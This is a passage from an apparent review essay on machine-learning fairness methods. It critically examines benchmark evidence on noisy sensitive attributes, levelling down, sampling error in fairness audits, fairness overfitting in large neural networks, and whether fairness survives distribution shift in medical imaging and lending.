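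The four tasks were public health insurance, employment, law school admission and hospital readmission of diabetes patients. Ghosh and colleagues flipped each person's recorded sex with a probability between 10% and 90%, and ran every test ten times. On each task, most classifiers were about equally accurate, with or without this noise. The exceptions included the 2013 representation method, whose accuracy was unstable on all four tasks. They recommend four classifiers that did well throughout: reweighting, a version of the reductions approach, one of the methods for noisy records, and adversarially reweighted learning, which doesn't use recorded sex.

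The last method's detailed results are less encouraging than its overall success suggests, which matters for lenders that are not allowed to record race or sex. Its fairness was unstable on the insurance task, and it did not equalise error rates on the employment task. It was stable and fair on the law school and diabetes tasks, but classifiers without any fairness component were also roughly fair on those tasks. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence that the method can close a large fairness gap.

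The fairness measure could also understate unfairness. It averages the differences between women and men in true positive rate and false positive rate, keeping their signs, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. If women's true positive rate is 10 points lower than men's and their false positive rate is 10 points higher, the measure is zero, even though the classifier violates equalized odds on both rates.

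Reweighting and the reductions approach also tended to remain fair at every level of noise. This is surprising because when each record of sex has a 50% chance of being flipped, the records carry no information about sex, and a constraint based on them cannot correct a gap between men and women. The reductions approach did not use sex when it classified new cases, so leaving out the attribute may have been enough to keep the gap small, with the constraint contributing little.

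Post-processing, which adjusts a trained model's decisions, did badly here. It produced the two least fair classifiers when the records were accurate. One method reverses decisions close to the threshold, and the other tries to equalise error rates while preserving calibration. Ghosh and colleagues did not test ordinary group thresholds, so their result does not contradict Cruz and Hardt, but it does show that post-processing methods vary widely in quality.

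### Better data sets

Many of these conclusions rely on the same few data sets. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) criticises Adult, COMPAS and German credit for contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and serious coding mistakes. Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS and German credit. They cite problems with how researchers gathered and measured the COMPAS data, and with the German credit records, which date from 1973 to 1975 and have coding problems that make it impossible to recover a person's sex accurately. A benchmark that reports the gap between men and women on German credit, as the 2022 one does, may therefore not be comparing men with women.

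*Bias Begins with Data* introduces FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular data sets that researchers can process in a standard way. Combining the data sets with their available sensitive attributes gives 136 test scenarios. For researchers who cannot run them all, an algorithm selects small but varied subsets. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), which studies how people can get an unfavourable decision changed, used 36 of the data sets and left out six others because they were too large.

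The number 44 somewhat overstates the variety. The 36 data sets in that study include four versions of the bank marketing data, three of COMPAS, and three of German credit plus a corrected edition. The four bank versions, for example, are not four independent tests of a method. FairGround makes it easier to check whether a result depends on the choice of data, but it does not by itself show which fairness method is best.

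### Private synthetic data

A recent benchmark tested fairness methods on synthetic records with noise added to protect people's privacy. Hospitals and banks sometimes share such records, which a program generates to resemble the real ones. Differential privacy, the usual standard, requires that changing one person's record alter the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ that is about 5%, and larger values give weaker protection. The noise tends to make models less accurate and can widen the gaps between groups.

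In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained three types of classifier on synthetic data, with twelve levels of privacy and eight fairness methods, and tested them on real records. They used Adult, COMPAS, census data from Utah and a simulated data set, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Models trained with a fairness method had smaller average gaps between groups than models trained on the synthetic data without one, by 12 points for true positive rates and 9 points for selection rates. The gap in accuracy between groups grew by 2 points.

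Training-time constraints changed accuracy little but reduced the gap less than the best post-processing methods. One version of the reductions approach gave consistent but moderate improvements, and another made little difference. The 2013 representation method nearly closed the gaps but lost a lot of accuracy, and on COMPAS the researchers sometimes could not train a classifier on its output. Two post-processing methods had the best overall balance between accuracy and fairness. One of them, which reverses decisions near the threshold, did badly in the benchmark with noisy records, so its success depends on the data, the fairness measure or the settings.

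It would be a mistake to conclude that constraints were the cheap option here because they preserved accuracy. A loose constraint always does that. To compare methods that stopped at different gaps, Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined accuracy and the gap $m$ into one score, the distance from a perfect and perfectly fair model:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12(1-\text{accuracy})^2+\tfrac12 m^2}$$

They also calculated it with the F1 score instead of accuracy. By this measure, the better of the two leading post-processing methods beat the better of the training-time methods in 79% of paired comparisons, and beat the best of the methods that alter the data in 73%. The formula gives accuracy and fairness equal weight, so a model with 80% accuracy and a gap of 5 points scores 0.15, while a model with 85% accuracy and a gap of 20 points scores 0.18 (lower is better). A lender that cared mainly about defaults would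 still prefer the second model.

The researchers suggest that training with constraints does worse because the model has to learn the correction from noisy records, while post-processing works on the finished predictions. Post-processing also had an advantage in the main experiment because the researchers calibrated it on real records, but it still did better when they calibrated it on private data. Tuning the training-time methods improved some results but didn't change the overall ranking.

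### Who bears the loss

Overall accuracy and the gap between groups do not show who is better or worse off. Suppose the lender in the loan pool wants equal opportunity, and repayers currently have a 90% chance of approval in group A and a 60% chance in group B. The lender could equalize these chances at 60% by turning away a random third of group A's high scorers. But 240 people in group A who would have repaid would lose their loans, nobody in group B would gain one, and accuracy would drop from 78% to about 67%. The lender could instead equalize the chances at 90% by approving three quarters of group B's low scorers. This would give loans to another 180 repayers and 270 defaulters in group B, take none away from group A, and lower accuracy to 73.5%.

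The first policy is an extreme case of levelling down, which closes a gap by making predictions worse for the better-served group without helping the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell objected in 2023 that the usual fairness metrics permit this because they measure only the difference between groups. Zietlow and colleagues found in 2022 that fairness methods in image recognition made predictions worse for every group, and most of all for the one that had been best served. A later study of image and text models with several sensitive attributes found that the methods harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) provides a framework for testing new methods on images with this problem in mind.

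Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, asked whether the same thing happens with tabular data. They applied eight fairness methods to income, reoffending, credit, bank marketing and healthcare data, using four types of model. This gave 32 tasks with a single sensitive attribute and 256 combinations of method and task, each run 20 times. The selection rate of the group that the ordinary models favoured, such as men in the income data, fell significantly in 52% of the combinations and rose in 7%. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose in 64% and fell in 3%.

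Before any correction, the true positive rate averaged 70.4% in the favoured group and 60.5% in the disadvantaged group, and the selection rate averaged 48.9% and 34.8%. The table gives the average change in percentage points for seven of the methods.

| Method | True positive rate, favoured | True positive rate, disadvantaged | Selection rate, favoured | Selection rate, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
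| Adversarial training | −4.9 | +4.3 | −2.6 | +0.6 |
| Reweighting | −5.8 | +5.5 | −4.3 | +3.6 |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | −4.3 | +2.5 | −2.4 | +4.4 |
| FairSMOTE (adds synthetic records) | −3.5 | +8.1 | −2.6 | +4.9 |
| LTDD (removes biased parts of features) | −4.4 | +4.4 | −3.3 | +3.1 |
| MAAT (combines a fair and an accurate model) | −4.3 | +3.5 | −2.5 | +3.1 |
| FairMask (replaces the attribute with a guess) | −1.4 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.4 |

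The eighth method, MirrorFair, raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate in 28 of the 32 tasks and lowered the favoured group's by an average of 1.8 points. So the usual outcome on tabular data was a gain for the disadvantaged group and a loss of about the same size for the favoured group, rather than levelling down. Chen and colleagues call this pattern a zero-sum trade-off.

Equal changes in rates can affect different numbers of people. The Adult data contain about twice as many men as women, and 32% of the men have high incomes compared with 11% of the women, so high-earning men outnumber high-earning women by nearly six to one. If the true positive rate falls by 4 percentage points for men and rises by 4 for women, nearly six men lose a correct positive prediction for every woman who gains one. In a population where the disadvantaged group is larger, more people could gain a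 correct positive prediction than lose one.

The disadvantaged group's false positive rate also rose in 61% of the combinations, which means that a larger share of the members who did not qualify for the favourable outcome received it. Chen and colleagues count this as a benefit because the outcome favours the person who receives it. That is reasonable for a defendant who avoids detention, but a borrower who gets an unaffordable loan may end up worse off.

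With two sensitive attributes, which divide people into four groups, the pattern was similar for the least and most favoured groups. The least favoured group's selection rate rose in 68% of cases, and the most favoured group's fell in 49%. The second most favoured group's rate fell in 25 of 84 cases and rose in 23, so a person's chance of being selected could depend on the choice of method.

Chen and colleagues then tried to avoid the losses by applying MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group and keeping the original decisions for the favoured group. Accuracy did not differ significantly from the full method's in 28 of the 32 tasks, and the disadvantaged group kept its gains. The gap in selection rates was significantly larger than with the full method in 16 tasks, because only the disadvantaged group's decisions had changed.

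They describe this as an improvement that harms no group, but it requires more favourable decisions overall. The overall selection rate rose by 3.3 points, compared with 2.3 points under the full method. That is possible for a lender with enough capital to make more loans, but not for an employer with a fixed number of vacancies. This approach also requires the employer to know each applicant's group and treat the groups differently, as group thresholds do.

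## Whether a constraint met in training holds on new records

The benchmarks tested their methods on records not used in training. This matters because a model can satisfy a fairness constraint on its training records and violate it on new records, even when both come from the same population. Chance is part of the reason, and large neural networks add another problem.

### A gap rests on few cases

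Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 1,000 new patients. The smaller group has 200 of them, and a fifth of each group is ill, so the smaller group's true positive rate depends on 40 people. If the rate is really 0.7, its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{40}}\approx0.07$$

The measured rate could easily be from 56% to 84%. Overall accuracy is measured on all 1,000 patients, so at 80% its standard error is only 1.3 percentage points.

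The larger group has 160 ill patients. If its true positive rate is 0.8, the real gap is 10 points and the standard error of the measured gap is 8, so about one test in ten would show the gap in the wrong direction. If the model had no real gap, the measured gap would still average about 6 points, because a chance difference counts as a gap whichever group it favours. Demographic parity is easier to check because it uses all 200 members of the smaller group, not just the 40 who are ill.

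Halving the standard error of an estimate takes four times as many cases. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, simulated groups in the same proportions, with true positive rates of 95% and 90%. They needed at least 96,000 labelled cases for a 95% chance of measuring the 5-point gap to within a point. About 3,500 would be enough to measure an overall accuracy of 90% that precisely. They also drew samples of 50 to 200 labelled cases from four real data sets, and many of the estimated gaps were two or three times too large or had the wrong sign.

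One proposed method also uses unlabelled cases. It learns from the labelled cases how far each group's scores are from its true risks, corrects the scores, and uses them to estimate the missing outcomes. This reduced the error considerably. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) helps auditors work out how many cases they need, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that ignoring sampling error leads to false alarms and missed harms.

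### Why new records often exceed the limit

Some models meet a fairness limit on their training records only by luck, so Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, expect small violations on new records from the same population. These occur even with a simple model that does not overfit. The most accurate model that meets a limit usually has a training gap right at that limit, so by chance its true gap is above the limit about half the time.

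A developer can aim for a smaller gap than the rule allows. In the loan pool, with 1,000 applicants per group, the parity gap has a standard error of about 2 points, so the lender would need to aim about 3.3 points below a limit to be 95% sure of meeting it. Each 10-point reduction in that gap lowered accuracy by one point, so this margin would lower it by about a third of a point. In the hospital example, the same assurance would require a 13-point margin on the true positive rate, which is larger than the gap most limits allow.

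Cotter and colleagues suggest fitting the model on one part of the data and setting the weight on the constraint with the other. They prove that the size of the violation then depends on the second part, not on the model's complexity. Woodworth and colleagues had used a similar idea for equalized odds in 2017, fitting a complicated model on one part and a simple correction on the other. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) likewise reports that some failures of post-processing reverse when the thresholds are fitted on held-out data.

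Splitting the data leaves fewer records to fit the model. In tests on Adult in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023), splitting only slightly increased how often the parity constraint held on new data, and error rates varied more. The paper's own method lets the developer choose how often the constraint should hold, and it achieved the chosen frequency.

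### When a network fits its training data perfectly

A large neural network can memorise its training records and predict every recorded outcome correctly. This satisfies equalized odds, so a penalty on unequal error rates is zero. The network can still make mistakes on new records, and these may fall mostly on one group.

Demographic parity does not have this problem. In the loan pool, a network that memorised the records would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B, leaving a 20-point gap for the penalty to act on. But the network can still overfit by closing that gap with approvals for 200 particular defaulters in group B, based on quirks in their records. Those quirks are irrelevant to new applicants, so group B's approval rate could fall back towards 60%.

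Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, tested fairness constraints on large networks. One task was to detect five conditions on chest X-rays, using 223,413 images for training and validation. The ordinary network's AUROC was about 0.95 on the training images and 0.75 on the validation images, a clear sign of overfitting. The average gap in AUROC between men and women was 0.002 in training but 0.047 on a separate test set. The test gap was larger with a penalty on unequal error rates (0.087) or a parity penalty (0.076). A penalty on the difference in training loss reduced it to 0.028, but the differences between age groups grew for one condition.

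They conclude that a penalty can make a network less fair than no penalty at all. The X-ray results are weak evidence for this, because the test set has only 234 images, about 105 of them from women. If 15 of those women had a given condition, an AUROC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.07, so gaps of this size could arise by chance. On the validation set of about 45,000 images, the average gap was between 0.005 and 0.011 for every method, so there was hardly any gap to correct.

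The face recognition results are more reliable. Face recognition systems turn a photograph into a list of numbers and look for the reference photograph with the closest list. Cherepanova and colleagues trained networks on more than 185,000 photographs of 9,177 people and tested them on photographs of 1,000 other people. The table shows results for the larger of their two networks. Gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap means that accuracy was higher for women.

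| Method | Gap in training | Men's accuracy, new people | Women's accuracy, new people | Gap, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.1 | 94.9% | 90.7% | 4.2 |
| Penalty on unequal loss | −1.6 | 93.3% | 89.9% | 3.4 |
| Stricter separation of women's faces | 0.4 | 93.8% | 85.7% | 8.1 |
| Half of men's labels swapped at random | −60.4 | 93.2% | 91.4% | 1.8 |

The penalty more than closed the gap in training, but only by cutting training accuracy from about 99% to 47%, and it removed only a fifth of the gap for new people. Stricter separation, which forces the network to keep different women's faces further apart, reduced the gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of people in the training data, but nearly doubled it for people the network had never seen.

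Swapping some men's identities at random worked better than either method. With 30% of the labels swapped, men's accuracy stayed at 94.9% and women's rose to 91.8%. But on the X-rays, corrupting labels lowered AUROC and changed the gap erratically. Applying the penalty to held-out photographs did not solve the problem. In the smaller network, a light penalty reduced the gap from 4.8 points to 4.3, and a heavier one increased it to 6.0.

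Recognising people who were absent from the training data is harder than classifying new records that resemble it, so these failures may overstate the problem for a lender or hospital.

### MinDiff and its remedies

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, studied the problem in a more ordinary classification task by testing MinDiff, a penalty included in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, increases with the difference between the two groups' score distributions among people with the positive outcome.

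Veldanda and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in 202,599 photographs of celebrities. Only 6% of the blond people are men, and networks miss a far larger share of them than of the blond women. The networks varied in width, some too small to memorise the training photographs and some large enough to do so, and the results were averaged over ten runs.

| Network | Penalty weight | Test error | Gap in share of blond people missed |
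|---|---|---|---|
| Small (width 5) | 0 | 4.7% | 48.8 points |
| Small (width 5) | 1.5 | 5.5% | 37.1 points |
| Large (width 64) | 0 | 5.0% | 42.5 points |
| Large (width 64) | 1.5 | 5.4% | 41.6 points |

In the small network, the penalty reduced the gap by about 12 points and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. In the large one, accuracy fell by 0.4 points and the gap barely changed. The training curves are consistent with memorisation, since a large network reached zero loss after about 20,000 of its 48,000 training steps, and the gap in training vanished at the same point. The test set has only about 180 blond men, so each gap has a standard error of nearly 4 points. But every network was tested on the same photographs, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than the individual figures.

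The remedies stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Early stopping ends training when the loss on validation data starts to rise. Weight decay keeps the parameters small. Flooding reverses the direction of training whenever the loss $L$ falls below a floor $b$, by replacing it with

$$|L-b|+b$$

To compare these remedies, Veldanda and colleagues added group thresholds that kept the gap within 10 points. The large network's error was then 5.8% without MinDiff and 6.1% with it. Adding early stopping or flooding to MinDiff reduced the error to 4.7%. MinDiff contributed to the reduction with early stopping, since error under early stopping fell from 5.5% to 4.7% as the weight on MinDiff rose from 0.5 to 1.5. On a second data set, of birds against different backgrounds, early stopping and weight decay worked well and flooding helped little. Smaller training batches helped only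 networks that were barely large enough to memorise the data.

Here, constrained training with early stopping, followed by thresholds, beat thresholds on an ordinary network by about a point. The comparison favours the constraint, though, because the ordinary network was trained without early stopping. The result complicates Cruz and Hardt's finding on tabular data that thresholds on the most accurate model were at least as good as constrained training.

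*Correcting Overparameterization Effects in Fair Empirical Risk Minimization* proposes pushing the gap on the training records past zero, in favour of the other group, so that it is near zero on new records. The paper also gives a way to estimate how far to push.

Even a small model can overfit a fairness constraint if few training records include the sensitive attribute. *FRAPPE* (2023) applied MinDiff to the Adult dataset with group membership known for only 0.1% of the training data, a few dozen people. The gap between groups disappeared on the training data but kept growing on the test data. When group membership was known for many records, both gaps stayed small.

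Large networks do not always overfit a fairness constraint. *Equal Improvability* (2022) found no overfitting of its constraint in a five-layer network trained on the German credit dataset. The constraint equalises rejected applicants' chances of being accepted after making some effort to improve. Like demographic parity, it does not depend on recorded outcomes, so it would still constrain a network that had memorised them.

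### Measuring fairness overfitting

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, define fairness overfitting as the gap on new records minus the gap on the training records. They prove an upper limit on its average size. For demographic parity, one version of the limit is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt n\left(\frac1{n_A+2}+\frac1{n_B+2}\right)\sqrt{I}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of training records in each group, $n$ is their total, and $I$ measures how much the finished model depends on which people happened to be in the training data. An algorithm that produced the same model from any sample would have $I=0$ and could not overfit. For a given $I$, 1,000 records split 900 to 100 give a limit 2.7 times as high as an even split.

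For equalized odds, the expression in brackets becomes $2/(n_{\min}+2)$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome. If the hospital's 1,000 patients were training records, the smallest combination would be the 40 ill members of the smaller group, and the limit would be nearly eight times the one for parity with the same $I$. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) similarly concludes that a parity gap measured in training carries over to new records if the model adapts little to its sample and neither group is too small. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) derives a different kind of limit for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity.

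Laakom and colleagues tested neural networks on COMPAS and Adult, with 1,050 runs for each method and training size. On COMPAS, with sex as the sensitive attribute, ordinary training and all three parity penalties overfitted, especially when there were few training records. Some penalties slightly reduced the overfitting, but in certain cases a penalty doubled it. A model that overfits more can still be fairer. If an ordinary model's gap grows from 15 points in training to 16 on new records, and a constrained model's grows from 1 to 3, the constrained model has overfitted twice as much but is still far fairer.

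More training data narrowed the test gap for some methods. With a direct penalty on the parity gap, the test gap between men and women on COMPAS fell from 5.6 points with 250 training records to 2.6 with 2,500. On Adult, it stayed between 3.7 and 3.9 points as the training set grew from 7,500 to 20,000 records, so overfitting probably explains little of the remaining gap.

Because the limit is lowest for equal groups, Laakom and colleagues also tried drawing half of each training batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS records, this cut the test gap from 2.6 points to 0.3 for the direct penalty and from 9.8 to 0.8 for a second, but only from 13.6 to 12.6 for the third. On Adult, it cut the direct penalty's gap from 3.8 points to 2.0. Balanced batches are worth trying. On Adult, though, more data no longer changed the gap, so balancing probably worked there by changing what the network learned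 from each group rather than by reducing overfitting, the theoretical reason for trying it.

### Leaving out or removing the attribute

Under fairness through unawareness, two people with the same remaining features always get the same decision, including on new records. This does not limit the gap between groups, and measuring that gap is just as hard. Ji and colleagues tested models that did not receive the sensitive attribute, and small samples still gave badly wrong estimates. The ordinary face recognition network was also unaware in effect, because it received only photographs, and its gap grew from 1.1 points in training to 4.2 for new people. *How Does Overparametrization Affect Performance on Minority Groups?* cites more encouraging experiments, in which larger models trained without group information predicted better for minority groups.

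Removing sensitive information from a representation depends on a group difference measured in the training sample, so it can also overfit. But full removal still works when a network has memorised the outcomes, because it does not compare predictions with outcomes. In the experiments by Parikh and colleagues, it kept the parity gap small on test data.

Nobody appears to have compared all three approaches by how much the gap between groups grows from training records to new records from the same population. The closest evidence is the face recognition study, which also tried removing gender adversarially, with extra layers on top of the larger network. With those layers but no removal, accuracy for new people was 94.1% for men and 89.5% for women, a gap of 4.6 points.

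| Removal | Men's accuracy | Women's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, applied to men's photographs | 92.1% | 88.8% | 3.3 points |
| Strong, applied to men's photographs | 87.7% | 85.9% | 1.8 points |
| Strong, applied to women's photographs | 92.2% | 83.8% | 8.4 points |

Mild removal on men's photographs did about as well as the penalty on unequal loss, which left a gap of 3.4 points. Strong removal narrowed the gap further by making recognition worse for both sexes, but it widened the gap when applied to women's photographs. The adversary could no longer identify gender, but a newly trained probe might have been able to. On this evidence, removal held up no better than the constraint, though the study covers only one data set and one version of each approach.

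## Whether fairness carries over to new populations and fields

A hospital may buy a diagnostic model that a company trained on another hospital's patients, and a lender may expand into a region where it has no repayment records. In both cases, the model is used on a different population from the one that supplied its training data. This difference is called a distribution shift, and it can change the model's fairness even if the model did not overfit.

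People who say that a fairness method works "across domains" may mean that a model trained with it stays fair when used on a new population, or that developers can use the method in lending, medicine and education by training a new model each time. Success with retraining is no evidence that a model will stay fair on a new population, because each new model is fitted to the population it will serve.

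### When a gap stays the same

A fixed model keeps the same parity gap in a new population if the distribution of features within each group stays the same. It keeps the same equalized-odds gap if the distribution of features stays the same within each combination of group and outcome. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) use these conditions in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* to work out why a model has become less fair.

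Equalized odds compares groups within each outcome class, so it can still hold when base rates change. This is why within-class removal still worked after a change in base rates in the proof by Parikh and colleagues. The same reasoning applies to an equalized-odds constraint or a set of group thresholds, because the condition does not depend on how the model was trained. Under either approach, demographic parity can fail when base rates change, so the choice of metric matters more here than the choice between constraints and removal.

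A further weakness of blind constraints is that they work through proxies, which differ from place to place. In the earlier hiring example, a biased test caused a 10-point gap, which a blind employer closed by adding 16.7 points for a feature that 80% of group B and 20% of group A had. If the employer used the same model in a city where 60% of group B and 40% of group A had the feature, the bonus would close only 3.3 of the 10 points. In a city where the shares were 95% and 5%, it would raise group B's average by 15 points relative to group A's, 5 more than needed. An employer who openly adds 10 points to every score in group B avoids both problems, as long as the test is equally biased everywhere.

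Removing sensitive information carries the same risk, since an encoder trained to hide the group in one city may not hide it in another where different features reveal it. Simply leaving out the group label would be consistently unfair, with the same 10-point gap in all three cities.

### Skin photographs and intensive care

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from 17 clinics in two US states. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points among new US patients and 12.86 points among 1,843 patients in Colombia.

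To find the cause, the researchers tested separately whether the patients, the diagnoses and the images differed between the two countries. They compared diagnoses after reweighting the cases to match age and sex, and compared images after matching diagnoses as well. All three differed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Three of the 27 diagnostic categories had significantly different frequencies even among patients of the same age and sex. The photographs differed partly because Colombian cases often included more of them. Neither of the conditions for a stable gap held, and a method designed for only one of these kinds of change would have missed the other two.

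A second model predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on general units at a Boston hospital and tested it on the same hospital's cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both. However, the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units, and more accurate for them in the cardiac units. A correction designed to help these patients in the general units could therefore have widened the gap in the cardiac units.

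Neither model had a fairness constraint, so the results show how much a gap can change without one, and therefore how wrong a correction of fixed size can become.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of models trained with fairness methods, in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on a collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The models covered four tasks (detecting fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or no abnormality) and four attributes (age, race, sex, and race combined with sex). For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the researchers used six training methods, each with 12 configurations and three random starts per configuration.

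One of the six methods was ordinary training. Two removed group information adversarially, one across all patients and the other within each diagnosis. A fourth resampled the data to balance the groups, and a fifth, GroupDRO, concentrated training on whichever group had the highest loss. The sixth averaged a model's parameters over training. The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the model missed.

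The fairness methods worked well on new patients from Boston. Ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and full adversarial removal could close that gap while keeping AUROC similar. But among models that identified X-rays with no abnormality, those with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups, as the impossibility proofs would suggest, and lower F1 scores.

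Models that predicted well in Boston also tended to predict well elsewhere, but their fairness carried over less reliably. For each of the 16 settings, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five settings, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. It was positive but below 0.5 in three settings and at least 0.5 in the other eight, reaching 0.98 for the setting that paired fluid around the lungs with age.

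These correlations describe only how the models rank, so every gap could have doubled even where the correlation was 0.98. Some of the negative results also rest on little evidence. The correlation for collapsed lungs by race and sex was −0.50, and its p-value of 0.004 implies that it was calculated from only about 30 models. Of the external data sets, only the Californian one records race, and Black women account for 2.6% of its images. If the test used the 15% of images set aside for testing, and collapsed lungs were equally common in every group, it included about 75 images of Black women with the condition.

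An earlier version of the study, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, traces one failure in detail. An ordinary model trained in California wrongly declared ill men and women healthy at nearly the same rate, with a gap of 0.1 points. In Boston that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap became

$$0.1+(3.9-0.8)=3.2\text{ points}$$

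A fairness constraint acts on the first term, which was already close to zero. To prevent the new gap, the developer would have needed a model that worked as well for women in Boston as for men there, and training data from California alone may not be enough to work out how to build one.

### Choosing the model that reveals least about the group

A developer who cannot see data from the new hospital still has to choose a model. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways to choose one using only data from Boston. They considered only models whose AUROC was close to that of the best ordinary model. They then measured how much larger the chosen model's fairness gap was than the smallest gap available at the new site, and averaged the result over 42 combinations of external data set, task and attribute.

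The researchers used a simple classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from each model's representations. The models for which it was least accurate had smaller fairness gaps at the new sites, on average, than the models with the smallest gaps in Boston. In a second comparison, they took the model with the smallest Boston gap from each of the six training methods. Of these, the model trained with full adversarial removal came closest to the best available fairness at the new sites.

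The reported p-values make the evidence for both findings look overwhelming, at about $10^{-93}$ for the selection rule and $10^{-117}$ for adversarial removal compared with ordinary training. With two sets of 42 results, the smallest p-value possible in the test that Yang and colleagues used would be around $10^{-24}$. They probably ran the test on 1,000 resampled averages for each option instead, and more resampling would lower the p-value further without adding evidence.

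On that assumption, the p-values imply that a randomly drawn average favours the low-information rule over the smallest-gap rule about 77% of the time. The figure drops to 59% when the researchers measure group information by AUROC instead of accuracy. Adversarial removal beats ordinary training about 80% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so the evidence favours removal but is far from conclusive. A comparison within each of the 42 combinations might be more decisive.

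The selection result may also owe less to removing race information than it seems. With 216 models per setting, the smallest measured gap will partly be luck. Collapsed lungs appear in 3.4% of the Boston images, so the measured gap for that condition depends on roughly 280 validation images of Black patients who have it. The classifier that predicts race can use every image of a patient whose race is known, so it gives a much steadier measurement. Selecting models by the steadier measurement can work better even if removing race information does little for fairness.

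The study does not test whether removal carries over better than a constraint, because it includes no method that keeps a gap within a limit. GroupDRO comes closest, but it tries to help the worst-served group and does not require equal error rates. Adversarial removal had a smaller average gap than GroupDRO and resampling, which is modest evidence in its favour. The selection rule is not evidence for removal as a training method, since a developer could also apply it to a set of constrained models.

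The AUROC requirement also excluded any model that became much worse at diagnosis after sensitive information was removed, so the result applies only to removal mild enough for the model to still diagnose well. Jones and colleagues' earlier argument suggests that removal might help at a new hospital, because a link between group and diagnosis in Boston may be absent in Vietnam.

In theory, within-class removal should have had the smallest average gap in error rates, because it keeps them equal when only base rates change. Full removal had the smallest gap instead. Yang and colleagues found that both the images and the base rates differed between sites, so the guarantee for within-class removal did not apply.

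No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment using models trained at other hospitals and including an explicit fairness constraint among the methods. The claim that removing sensitive information transfers better than fairness constraints do therefore rests mainly on one collection of training images.

### When the mix of groups changes

A fairness constraint can also make a model more accurate in a new population. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) worked out when this happens if only the sizes of the groups change. They assumed that any given model has the same error rate within each group before and after the change.

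Let $R_1$ and $R_0$ be the ordinary model's error rates for the majority and the minority, with $R_0$ the higher of the two. Let $R_F$ be the error rate of a model constrained to be equally accurate for both. If the majority makes up a share $a$ of the new population, the constrained model makes fewer errors overall when $aR_1+(1-a)R_0>R_F$, that is, when

$$a<\frac{R_0-R_F}{R_0-R_1}$$

Suppose the ordinary model has an error rate of 10% for the majority and 30% for the minority, and the constrained model has an error rate of 16% for each. The constraint then reduces overall errors only if the majority makes up less than $14/20$, or 70%, of the population. It raises the overall error rate from 12% to 16% in a population that is 90% majority, and lowers it from 20% to 16% in an evenly split one. If the constraint worked purely by levelling down, so that both groups had an error rate of 30%,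 the limit would be zero and the constraint could never reduce overall errors.

Maity and colleagues proved a stronger result for constraints that compare people with the same outcome, such as equalized odds. Training on skewed data under the constraint recovers the best model for the new population if that model satisfies the constraint and each outcome is equally common in both populations. Under these conditions, the mix of groups within each outcome can be skewed to any degree. The first condition alone is not enough, because they construct a case in which the best model for the new population is perfectly fair and the constraint still lowers accuracy there.

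One experiment used the reductions approach to compare a tight limit on equalized odds with a loose one. The minority's share of the simulated training data ranged from 2% to 50%, while the test population was always split evenly between the two groups. The tightly constrained model had nearly the same accuracy whatever the minority's share. When the minority made up 2% of the training data, the loosely constrained model misclassified all of the minority's negative cases, which were a quarter of the test population.

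The effect was smaller on COMPAS. Maity and colleagues divided defendants into four groups by sex and race and built a test set with equal numbers from each group. Over 100 random splits, the tight constraint raised average accuracy on that set from 63.4% to 65.2%, but lowered it from 66.8% to 66.0% on test data with the original mix of groups.

The theory depends on error rates within each group staying the same in the new population. Maity and colleagues say that enforcing equal performance is pointless if they change, since equality in training may not carry over. In the X-ray study, they did change. The theory therefore suits a lender whose new customers include more women but otherwise resemble its old ones, and not a hospital with different scanners and patients.

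### Income models in other US states

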